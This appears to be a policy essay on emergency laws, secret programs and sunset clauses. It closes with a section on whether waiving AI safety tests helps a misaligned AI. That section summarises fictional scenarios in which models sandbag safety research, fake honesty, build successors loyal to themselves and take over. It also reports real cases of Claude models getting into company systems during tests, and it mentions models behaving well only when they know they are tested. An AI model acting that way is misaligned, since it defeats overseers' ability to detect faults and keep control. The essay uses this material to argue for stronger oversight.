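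Groves was also willing to set aside a security check when it threatened to slow him down. In July 1943 he ordered his staff to clear Oppenheimer, "irrespective of the information" they had about his past links to communists, because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Groves appears to have been right about Oppenheimer, but he was responsible both for finishing the bomb quickly and for deciding which risks were acceptable.

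### The fight over the Army's bill

The War Department had begun drafting a peacetime law on atomic energy before the war ended. On October 3, 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass the bill quickly. It became known as the May-Johnson bill, after Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson.

The bill would have created a commission with control over nuclear materials, plants, patents and technical information. Military officers could have held its two top executive posts, and scientists could have gone to prison for sharing information without permission. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a petition in which scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge warned that the commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its security rules could hide what it did.

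May held a single day of hearings, on October 9. Groves and Bush both supported the bill. Szilard and other critics called the short hearing a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". But *The Manhattan Project* records that three of the project's most eminent physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings.

The bill's opponents formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists and ran it from a small Washington office with one secretary. They lobbied members of Congress and won support from the League of Women Voters and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a labor federation. TIME's *THE ATOMIC AGE* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

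May agreed to a second day of hearings on October 18, at which Szilard testified. The House committee then began to rework the bill, and Truman withdrew his support.

Senator Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy and became its chairman. The physicist Edward Condon, one of the Army's critics, advised the committee, and its members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics. On December 20, McMahon introduced his own bill, which put five full-time civilian commissioners in charge. Groves objected that its security rules were weak and that it gave the military too small a role.

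Groves got part of what he wanted. He persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to propose a military liaison board, according to the Nuclear Museum. Under the resulting Vandenberg amendment, a committee of officers would advise the commission. The officers could not overrule the commission, but they could take a dispute to their civilian superiors, who could appeal to the president.

*United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* reports that the House passed McMahon's bill by 265 votes to 79 in July 1946, and that the May-Johnson bill had also provided for civilian control. The scientists' slogan of civilian against military control therefore exaggerated the difference between the bills, though McMahon's made it much harder for officers to run the program. Truman signed the act on August 1, 1946, and the new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on January 1, 1947.

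### What came back and what didn't

| Check | During the war | After the 1946 act |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian management | An Army general ran the program | Five civilian commissioners, whom the Senate had to confirm |
| Oversight by Congress | Seven leaders knew about the bomb by mid-1944 | A permanent committee of 18 members |
| Control of spending | The money was hidden in vague budget lines | Congress voted money for a named agency |
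| Open research | Scientists needed permission to share their results | Nuclear information stayed secret unless the commission released it |

The new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had nine members from each chamber, no more than five of whom could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of all its activities, without waiting for someone like Engel to ask. From 1963, Congress also had to authorize the commission's entire budget in advance, and the committee reviewed it first.

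The committee supported the program more than it restrained it. In a pamphlet about its work, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) cited the hydrogen bomb as a project it had "expedited and supported". In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash program to build the bomb. McMahon, by then the committee's chairman, pressed for the program, and Truman approved it. The 1946 act had made sure that the president would hear a second opinion, but the public learned of the dispute too late to have much say. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, after critics complained that it was too close to the program.

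Physicists had published their work on fission freely before the war, but that openness did not return afterward. The 1946 act created a category called "restricted data", which covered almost everything about making nuclear weapons and producing the materials for them. A document normally becomes secret only when officials decide it should be, but restricted data is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government, and it remains secret until officials release it. The maximum penalty for the most serious disclosures, made with intent to harm the United States, was death.

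Congress made the bill's secrecy rule stricter while working on it, partly because news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke in February 1946. The rule is still in force. In 1979 the government used it to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

The Army wanted to keep its power and had allies in Congress, but it lost most of the program. That counts against the strongest form of Higgs's ratchet. But the government as a whole emerged from the war with lasting control over a field of science, as Higgs would have expected. The bomb also fits Barnett's argument about losses that can't be undone. Changing who managed the weapons couldn't erase the knowledge of how to build them, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

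### Why Congress could act

The war was over, so officials could no longer argue that a debate would delay victory. The public also knew about the program, because Truman had announced the bomb on the day of the Hiroshima attack and the Army had published a long technical history of the project within a week. Officials had kept Congress uninformed, and they ended much of that secrecy themselves.

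The scientists mattered because they could explain the bomb without the Army's help. They were famous, and the government still needed them. Many also felt responsible for what they had built.

The Army itself brought the question to Congress because it wanted a permanent peacetime law. This gave opponents a bill to criticize and a vote to win. If officials could have kept their wartime arrangements, the scientists would have had to persuade Congress to draft a bill from scratch.

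The U.S. Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* before it understood where the technology would lead. The Act states that the civilian effects of atomic energy "cannot now be determined". People who say it is too early to legislate on AI could likewise admit that its effects are unknown and still pass a law.

These conditions might not exist after an AI emergency. An AI race may have no clear end, and a government that gained a decisive advantage from a secret model would have good reason not to announce it. Security clearances or company contracts might prevent the engineers who understood the model from speaking. The government also might not need a new law if it could keep using contracts and the Defense Production Act.

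### What legislators can learn about secret programs today

Edmondson describes the journalist Tim Weiner's theory that the "expediting production" money of 1944 started the "black budget", the government spending that officials hide for security reasons. Congress now has formal rules for secret programs, but some of those rules let officials tell only a few members.

A special access program is a classified program with tighter limits on access than its level of secrecy normally requires. The defense secretary must report to Congress's defense committees every year on the Pentagon's special access programs and notify them before starting a new one. But the secretary can waive reporting requirements for a program if including the information would harm national security. For these "waived" programs, the secretary must give the information only to the chair and senior minority member of each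 chamber's armed services and appropriations committees, eight people in all.

A different rule covers covert actions, which are secret operations meant to influence events abroad without revealing the government's role. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can brief only the "Gang of Eight", made up of the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees. Since 2010, presidents have had to explain in writing why they are limiting a briefing, review that decision within 180 days, and give the other committee members a general description of the operation.

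Both rules are better than the arrangements of 1944, because they create a legal duty and guarantee that members of the minority party hear something. But a briefing is of little use to a legislator who can't ask an expert about it. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, heard about the Bush administration's secret surveillance program. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said that without help from staff or lawyers he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy in a safe, and the program continued.

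Legislators would find it at least as hard to judge a secret AI model. Officials could truthfully tell them that the model had passed its safety tests, but the legislators would need technical staff to ask whether it had behaved well only because it recognized that it was being tested.

### Could a government hide an AI program?

The Manhattan Project was difficult to hide because it needed new factories and towns, such as Oak Ridge. A secret AI program would not need them, because it could start from an existing model's weights and employ far fewer people.

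But utilities, local officials and satellite companies would notice a data center large enough to train a frontier model. They would find it much harder to learn what was happening inside, since the same chips can train a commercial chatbot or a model for planning cyberattacks. The government could also use part of a company's existing data center, leaving nothing new to see from outside.

The funding for a secret AI program might also be easier to hide. Statecraft estimates that the $800 million of 1944 equals roughly $12 billion today, which would put the bomb's full $2.2 billion at about $33 billion. The Army had to ask Congress for that money, which gave Engel his leverage. AI companies pay for most of their own data centers and research. A government that used their chips and models might need so little money from Congress that an appropriations committee could read every line of the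 budget and miss the program.

A better rule would therefore make officials report their use of computing power as well as their spending. Congress could require them to notify a committee whenever a classified program uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, even if a private company pays. The committee would need its own cleared technical experts, with access to test results from every compartment. The 1946 duty to keep legislators "fully and currently informed" is a good starting point, and a similar duty for AI would have let at least some legislators see the unpublished 2026 framework.

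The committee should not also be responsible for promoting AI, or it could become as attached to the program as the Joint Committee became to atomic energy. It would need the information before officials used the model or shared its weights, because nobody can reliably recall them once they are copied.

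## Emergency laws passed in haste and whether their powers lapse

Congress took ten months after World War II to decide who would control the atomic bomb. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it rewrote American surveillance law in six weeks and set an end date for some of the new powers. These sunset clauses, which end a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, are a common concession in rushed laws. A legislature that suspended an AI safety test in a crisis would probably also promise that the suspension was temporary, so it matters how often such promises are kept.

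### The Patriot Act

A committee normally hears from the people a bill would affect, and its members propose changes. The House Judiciary Committee did some of this in October 2001 and approved, 36 to 0, an anti-terrorism bill that would end most of the new surveillance powers after two years. House leaders then replaced this bill overnight with one closer to what the Bush administration wanted, and the House voted on the replacement the same day.

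The final text of the USA PATRIOT Act ran to more than 300 pages, and few members can have read all of it before voting. It came to the House floor on October 23 under a procedure that allows no amendments. The House passed it the next day, the Senate on October 25, and President Bush signed it on October 26.

Sixteen of the USA PATRIOT Act's surveillance provisions were set to expire on December 31, 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. One of the two that stayed temporary, section 215, let the FBI demand business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and Congress kept extending it.

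In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had been using section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. The public had not known this when Congress renewed the power in 2010 and 2011, and neither had many legislators. When section 215 next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then restored it with a ban on bulk collection.

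It lapsed again on March 15, 2020, and Congress has not restored it. Both chambers had passed versions of a renewal, but President Trump threatened a veto and House leaders gave up. The FBI could still use the lapsed power in investigations that had begun before that date. For new investigations, it had to rely on an earlier, narrower one that covers companies such as hotels and car-rental firms.

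Section 215 supports the case for sunset clauses, because the 2015 deadline forced a negotiation that ended bulk collection. But that change came only after more than 13 years and a leak, and most of the other temporary powers had become permanent at the first deadline.

### Britain's Coronavirus Act

The British government introduced its Coronavirus Bill on March 19, 2020. The House of Commons debated every stage of it on March 23, and it became law two days later. Its 300-odd pages covered matters as different as registering retired doctors and detaining people who might be infectious.

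The Act had a two-year limit, and after pressure from members of Parliament the government added a Commons vote every six months. Members could keep or end the temporary powers only as a whole, so a vote against detention was also a vote against the extra doctors. The Commons kept the powers by 330 votes to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a recorded vote in October 2021.

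The rush led to mistakes. The Crown Prosecution Service reviewed the charges police brought under the Act in its first year and found that every one was wrong. Officers had often used the detention power against people who were simply out during lockdown.

Most of the UK's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired on schedule in March 2022, and ministers had dropped some of its powers earlier. A few provisions lasted six months longer, and Parliament used another law to keep remote court hearings. This looks like one of the clearest cases of emergency powers ending as promised.

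But the lockdowns in England rested mainly on a different law, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984. It has no end date, and in urgent cases it lets ministers make rules before Parliament approves them. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, counted more than 500 sets of pandemic regulations under various laws, and some took effect within hours of publication. The government chose not to use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, under which emergency rules lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days even if it does. South Africa's government also avoided its constitution's strict emergency rules during the pandemic.

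If a government waived AI tests under a temporary law but could also waive them under a permanent one, the expiry of the temporary law would change little.

### France's state of emergency

After terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris on November 13, 2015, President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law passed during the Algerian War. It could last only 12 days without Parliament's approval. On November 19 the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend it for three months.

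The emergency let officials search homes and confine people to a town without asking a judge first. Police carried out more than 4,000 searches. They also confined two dozen climate activists during the UN summit in Paris that December, though nobody suspected them of terrorism.

Parliament extended the emergency six times. It did so in July 2016 after an attack in Nice killed 86 people less than two weeks before the emergency was due to end. President Emmanuel Macron let the emergency expire on November 1, 2017, two days after signing a law that gave officials milder versions of the same powers. The law let them search homes with a judge's approval, restrict a suspect's movements, close places of worship and set up security zones. The new powers apply only to terrorism, so officials cannot use them against climate activists.

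The 2017 law set its most disputed powers to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended the deadline and then made those powers permanent in July 2021. The declared emergency had ended and judges had regained some of their role, but the government's powers did not return to their 2015 level.

### Section 702, which lapsed but still operates

The Bush administration's secret surveillance program became law in stages. Congress passed the Protect America Act in August 2007, just before its summer recess, with a six-month limit. It lapsed in February 2008, and in July Congress replaced it with a longer-lasting law that included section 702. This section lets intelligence agencies make American phone and internet companies hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026)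 describes section 702 as an effort to write key parts of the program into law.

The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. Critics in both parties have tried to change this at each renewal.

Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The 2024 renewal included 56 changes, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit*. It wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into law, and FBI figures show such searches falling from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025 (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)). In testimony to Congress, Goitein (2026) warned that the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches. A sunset clause also gives people who want broader powers a chance to ask for them, and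 Goitein objected that the 2024 renewal greatly widened the range of companies the government can compel to help.

The 2024 renewal lasted only two years. In April 2026 Congress extended the deadline by ten days while members argued about privacy. The House then passed a three-year extension by 235 votes to 191 (Bloomberg Government, *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries*, 2026). The Senate declined to take it up (The Washington Times, 2026), so both chambers agreed to another short extension, to June 12.

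A longer deal seemed possible until early June, when Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte ran the federal housing finance agency and was known for using that job against Trump's opponents. Democrats who normally supported the surveillance refused to renew it while Pulte was Trump's choice (Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026)). On June 11 the House failed to pass another short extension, and section 702 lapsed the next day.

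The surveillance continued. *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that orders and directives already in effect remain so until their own expiry dates. In March, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the program in secret, reportedly approved a year of collection. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the agencies can therefore continue until March 17, 2027. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of $250,000 a day.

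If Congress hasn't acted by then, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so most of the program would probably have to stop.

Congress had not renewed section 702 by December 4, 2026. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked for its return, and the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees wanted to act before the new Congress meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported that supporters hoped to add it to the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil-society groups objected that this would avoid a proper debate and vote.

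In a letter of June 6, two Republican committee chairs, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies draft an executive order, if necessary, to "remedy the gap" that the lapse would leave.

### The emergencies that presidents renew

When the law behind American export controls lapsed in August 2001, President Bush declared a national emergency to keep the controls in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018, the law that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's Fable 5, but presidents kept renewing the emergency.

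Goitein counted 43 national emergencies in effect in May 2024. Since returning to office, Trump has declared more than ten and ended a few older ones, so the total is now probably about 50. The oldest, over Iran, had lasted 47 years by November 2026. About ten date from 2001 or earlier, including one from 1994 over the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Most of the rest date from the past two decades.

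A president can extend a national emergency with only a yearly notice, but extending the surveillance power in section 215 required a new law. If Congress is divided, the emergency continues and the surveillance power lapses.

### What ended and what stayed

| Power | What ended | What legislators renewed | What moved into permanent law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot Act surveillance, 2001 | Section 215 and two related powers, in March 2020 | The same powers, several times from 2006 to 2019 | 14 of the 16 temporary provisions, in 2006 |
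| Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Most of the Act, by March 2022 | The temporary powers, at three six-monthly reviews | Remote court hearings, through another law |
| French state of emergency, 2015 | The emergency itself, in November 2017 | The emergency, six times | Milder powers to search, restrict movement and close places of worship, by 2021 |
| Section 702, 2008 | The statute, in June 2026, though collection continues | The power, in 2012, 2018 and 2024, and briefly twice in 2026 | Nothing so far |

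The American powers lapsed in 2020 and 2026 because Congress could not agree on a renewal, not because majorities in both chambers decided that the country would be better off without them. Opponents only had to prevent a deal, and unrelated events (a veto threat and the choice of Pulte) helped them. This suggests that the default matters more than the length of the time limit. A waiver of an AI safety test should therefore end if legislators do nothing.

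Public knowledge also helped these powers lapse. Section 215 became hard to renew after Snowden showed how officials were using it, and the British public knew about the pandemic rules. Members of both parties opposed the American surveillance powers, so neither party's leaders could easily force a renewal through.

Emergency powers also seem easier to end when officials have a replacement. The FBI had its older power to obtain records, the British government had the 1984 Act, and Macron waited until the new law was ready. Officials therefore give up less when an emergency law ends than it appears. These are only four cases, all famous, so they can't show how much each feature mattered.

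Legal scholars disagree about whether sunset clauses improve decisions. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws suit new dangers because legislators can learn from experience before deciding again. In *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), John Finn doubted that legislators seriously reconsider anti-terrorism laws in this way. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 supports Finn's view. Parliament passed it in about two days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, then kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took over in 2001.

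Gersen's argument would be stronger for AI if the government had to publish the results of each waiver before the renewal vote. Otherwise legislators would know little more than they did when they first approved the waiver. Section 702 also shows why a waiver must specify what happens to models that have already skipped a test. If the waiver followed the same rule as the surveillance orders, those models could stay in use long after it ended.

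### Do emergencies damage democracy?

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney tested whether emergencies lead to lasting losses in democratic quality. They compared how often it declined in years with and without a state of emergency, across 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. Democracies were 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency. For example, a country with a 4% chance of declining in an ordinary year would have a 7% chance in an emergency year.

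That effect is alarmingly large, but emergency powers may not cause all of it. Wars, terrorism and economic collapse lead governments to declare emergencies and can also damage democracy directly. Researchers can adjust for measures of a crisis such as its death toll, but two countries with similar tolls may face very different threats.

Democratic decline can also lead to emergencies, since a leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare one. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament voted 137 to 53 to let Viktor Orbán's government rule by decree with no end date. The government gave up those powers in June, but later declared new emergencies over the pandemic and then over the war in Ukraine. Hungarian democracy had been declining for a decade by 2020, so the emergency was probably as much a result of that decline as a cause of it.

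Ackerman's rising majority requirements would have stopped Orbán only at the last step, because his supporters cast 72% of the votes, enough to pass the 70% threshold but not the 80% one.

In *Emergencies* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that, after adjusting for severity, natural disasters killed more people in countries whose constitutions give the executive more extra power in an emergency. They had not expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. Basic rights also suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

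This finding conflicts with Posner and Vermeule's expectation that a freer executive protects people better, but it is only a correlation. A country with weak public services may write broad emergency powers into its constitution because it copes badly with disasters, and people would die in an earthquake because of those weak services whatever powers the constitution granted.

### Parliaments and courts during COVID-19

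The pandemic gave researchers a better comparison because nearly every government faced a similar threat at the same time. *COVID-19 and Legislative Activity* (Israel Waismel-Manor and colleagues, 2020) studied legislatures in 159 countries and found no relationship between how badly the virus had hit a country and how far its legislature had cut back its work. This suggests that infection was not the real reason for closing parliaments. Legislatures in weak democracies were more likely to face limits.

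*Pandemic Backsliding* (2021), by Amanda Edgell and colleagues, tracked violations of democratic standards, such as emergency measures without a time limit and restrictions on the legislature, in 144 countries. Governments that committed more violations did not have lower death rates. The study can't rule out a small benefit, because official death counts are unreliable in some of those countries, but its findings make it hard to claim that setting the legislature aside was necessary to save lives.

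Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg were more optimistic about checks on the executive. In *The Bound Executive* (2021), titled in response to Posner and Vermeule's *The Executive Unbound*, they surveyed the pandemic response in more than 100 countries and found that courts, legislatures and regional governments often constrained national leaders.

Some courts quickly issued important rulings on emergency measures. Kosovo's constitutional court struck down limits on movement within weeks because the government had imposed them without proper authority from parliament. In April 2020 Israel's Supreme Court held that the domestic security service could not keep tracking infected people's phones unless parliament passed a law authorizing it. Parliament passed one, so the tracking did not end, but the ruling forced a public debate and set limits.

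Ginsburg and Versteeg show that courts and legislatures can act during an emergency, which the strongest version of the deference thesis denies. Their survey doesn't show how leaders would have behaved without those checks. If a court never ruled against the government, the court might have been timid, or the government might have stayed within the law because it expected to lose in court if it didn't.

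Pandemic lockdowns affected almost everyone, so many people had a reason to sue. If a government secretly waived a safety test for an AI model, nobody could sue until they found out, and even then they might struggle to show that the waiver had harmed them. Courts would therefore probably protect checks on AI less well than their pandemic record suggests.

### AI provisions in must-pass bills

Congress has not yet passed a major AI law in an emergency. But members often try to put AI provisions into must-pass bills, such as the annual defense bill or a large budget package. Members who dislike one provision may still vote for the whole bill because they want the rest, so these bills can cause some of the same problems as laws passed in a crisis.

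In May 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. The moratorium took up about two pages of a bill more than a thousand pages long. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, later admitted that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

The Senate had several weeks to notice the state AI moratorium. Microsoft, Meta and Trump's technology advisers supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). The Markup (2025) reported that some Republicans opposed it because they worried about deepfakes, jobs and states' rights. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas over cutting the moratorium to five years, and when their talks failed, she moved to strike it (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly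 passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025)). The Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, during a 27-hour voting session, as Inside Privacy noted.

The moratorium had more support than the lopsided vote suggests, since senators tend to join the winning side once a measure is clearly lost. But the vote shows that considering a provision separately can defeat it. The House had approved the moratorium as part of a budget, and hardly any senators would defend it on its own.

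In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add a similar ban to the defense bill, which StateScoop reported lawmakers were due to finalize that week. Neither chamber had included such a ban in the version it passed. Nobody had published a text either, and MacKenzie, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained about this. The attempt failed within weeks. Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the ban but said he was looking for other places (Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025)).

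The White House then returned to an executive order it had floated in November, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025). Trump signed an order on December 11. It could tell federal agencies to challenge state laws, but it could not repeal them. Congress had protected the state laws by refusing to act, and it later ended section 702 in much the same way.

Supporters changed tactics in 2026. In March the White House proposed a national framework that would preempt state laws and shield developers from some lawsuits (Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026)). By June it was offering to support bills on children's online safety and deepfakes if Congress overrode some state AI laws, with Blackburn leading the talks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The offer addressed one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. But in mid-September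 Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still found no consensus on AI rules.

Less controversial provisions have done much better. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come through the annual defense bill, according to Lawfare. The bill enacted in December 2025 has a title on AI and other new technologies and orders the armed services to try using AI to maintain vehicles. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) notes that the Act also responds to the risks of AI. A must-pass bill can therefore create a check as well as remove one. But this route works best for measures that the armed services committees already want, and few people outside Congress read those measures before they become law.

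Critics defeated the moratorium because they had six weeks to find it, they got a separate vote on it, and no crisis made delay look dangerous. After a major AI-enabled attack, they might have less time and no separate vote, and delay might look dangerous. The Patriot Act's history suggests that congressional leaders would then offer a time limit to win over doubters.

The House draft that Roll Call reported in June 2026 would override state laws for only three years. If Congress passed it, the states would then get their authority back unless members voted for an extension, which is the right default. But AI companies would have three years to persuade Congress to make the override permanent. Even if they failed, the states would regain their powers only after developers had released several more generations of models.

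## Whether suspending safety tests and release gates would help a misaligned AI

A three-year override of state AI laws, or a 90-day waiver of a safety test, makes misaligned AI more dangerous only if the missing check would have caught a problem. For a waiver to end in catastrophe, a crisis must first make delay look too harmful, leading a government or company to skip a test. The model must have a serious fault that the test would have exposed. People must then give the model wide-ranging or sensitive work, and it must gain access that nobody can easily revoke.

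These steps give a rough way to estimate *q*, the extra chance of catastrophe from skipping a test. Let *m* be the chance that the model has a serious hidden fault, *c* the chance that the test would catch it and the developer would act, and *h* the chance that an uncaught fault ends in catastrophe. Then *q* = *m* × *c* × *h*. If *m* is 5%, *c* is 20% and *h* is 1%, *q* is one in 10,000. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers. Most disagreement about release gates is about *c* and *h*.

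### How plausible is each step?

A crisis could plausibly lead someone to skip a test. Defense Secretary Hegseth was already playing down "imperfect alignment" in January 2026, without any emergency over AI. But a crisis can also make officials more restrictive, as with the June order against Fable 5.

Anthropic is holding back a model that would be an obvious candidate for a waiver. On November 30, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). He said that without better safeguards, the model was more likely to help criminals or to take unauthorized actions such as hacking. Anthropic also limited its employees' use of the model, and may extend the delay in January. If a cyberattack blacked out several cities before then, officials would probably want the model at once,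 and the obvious way to get it would be to skip the unfinished safeguards. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to withhold it if they see signs of trouble.

Dangerous behavior can also go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three of them in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January, but staff discovered it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious.

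These cases are weak evidence of misalignment, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. They also show that testing carries risks, since developers usually run such tests with a model's safeguards off. But Anthropic found the fourth case because an outside evaluator was going to review the records, and a secret waiver would remove that kind of pressure.

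The last step, access that is hard to withdraw, can happen without any scheming by the model. In February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude but gave some of them six months to do so, even though the model was doing nothing to prevent its removal.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a work of fiction, is the best-known account of the whole chain. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues say much of the scenario is guesswork.

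Several checks weaken early in the story. In February 2027 China steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models. The government responds by requiring security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some employees who sympathize with AI safety, for fear they might become whistleblowers. OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute, but only before external deployment, so the British learn nothing about the models it uses internally.

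By September 2027 the newest of these, Agent-4, does most of OpenBrain's research and runs its cybersecurity. An older model, Agent-3, notices that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when engineers add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do the work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when its tasks give it no reason to.

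The safety team writes a memo asking to freeze Agent-4 until the team has done more tests. Executives answer that the evidence is circumstantial and that DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times in October, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House then sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using the model.

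In the first ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little, and the warning signs disappear although the fault remains. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people, and OpenBrain starts using it internally in November. Senior officials soon talk to Agent-5 for hours a day and rely on it for both work and companionship. In 2028 the United States and China both set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive the usual red tape. Two years later, the AI that runs the zones kills almost everyone.

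In the second ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share memories and brings in several dozen outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies of the model until the copies contradict one another, which finally persuades the company to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold, but people can read its reasoning.

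OpenBrain loses its lead by pausing, so the president uses the Defense Production Act (DPA) to close the advanced AI projects of five American competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. In the first ending, officials had only drawn up a plan to do this. Emergency power therefore supports caution in *AI 2027*, whereas its critics usually fear the opposite. It also leaves a handful of executives and officials in charge of the most powerful technology in the world, and some of them fantasize about taking over.

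The economic zones appear in both endings of AI 2027, so waiving permits there does not by itself determine who survives. It is disastrous only when a misaligned AI runs the zones. The decision that matters is whether to use the AI internally, because Agent-4 is never sold to the public and a release gate that covered only public releases would not have applied to it.

### What the authors argue and what they assume

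| Step in *AI 2027* | Support for it |
|---|---|
| Agent-4 learns to look honest without being honest | Argued: outside a narrow area, its training can't tell honest answers from ones that only look honest |
| An older model catches it | Assumed: the authors think it "very plausible" that nobody would |
| DeepCent stays close behind | Partly argued, from the stolen weights and China's smaller supply of chips |
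| Congress and the courts fail to stop OpenBrain | A footnote calls them too slow, too divided, too deferential or too poorly informed |
| The committee votes 6–4 | Assumed: two members change sides between the endings |
| Rival companies give up their computing power | Assumed: their leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project |

The scenario depicts both votes from the same starting point, so it can't be used to predict how a real committee would decide. It is more useful for showing what the members would argue about, which is whether suggestive evidence of a fault should outweigh a confident claim about a rival.

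The legal part of the proposal is thin. The proposal itself describes taking the data centers of unwilling companies as "a huge political and legal nightmare". The Defense Production Act no longer lets the government take property, so the plan probably depends on the owners' consent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also suggests that the Act might let the government bring AI development under its direct control.

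Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, tells a similar story about a model called U3, which automates its developer's research. People worry about its alignment and about reasoning they can't follow, but they mostly ignore these worries because of commercial and geopolitical competition. U3 pretends to cooperate while it secretly takes control of the company's computers. People can ignore warnings in this way without a declared emergency, so limits on emergency powers would do little to prevent it. Only a rule requiring the company to act on the warning would help.

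In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI automates coding in March 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, has since revised his forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts his median date for a similar milestone at mid-2028, earlier than his previous estimate of late 2029. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

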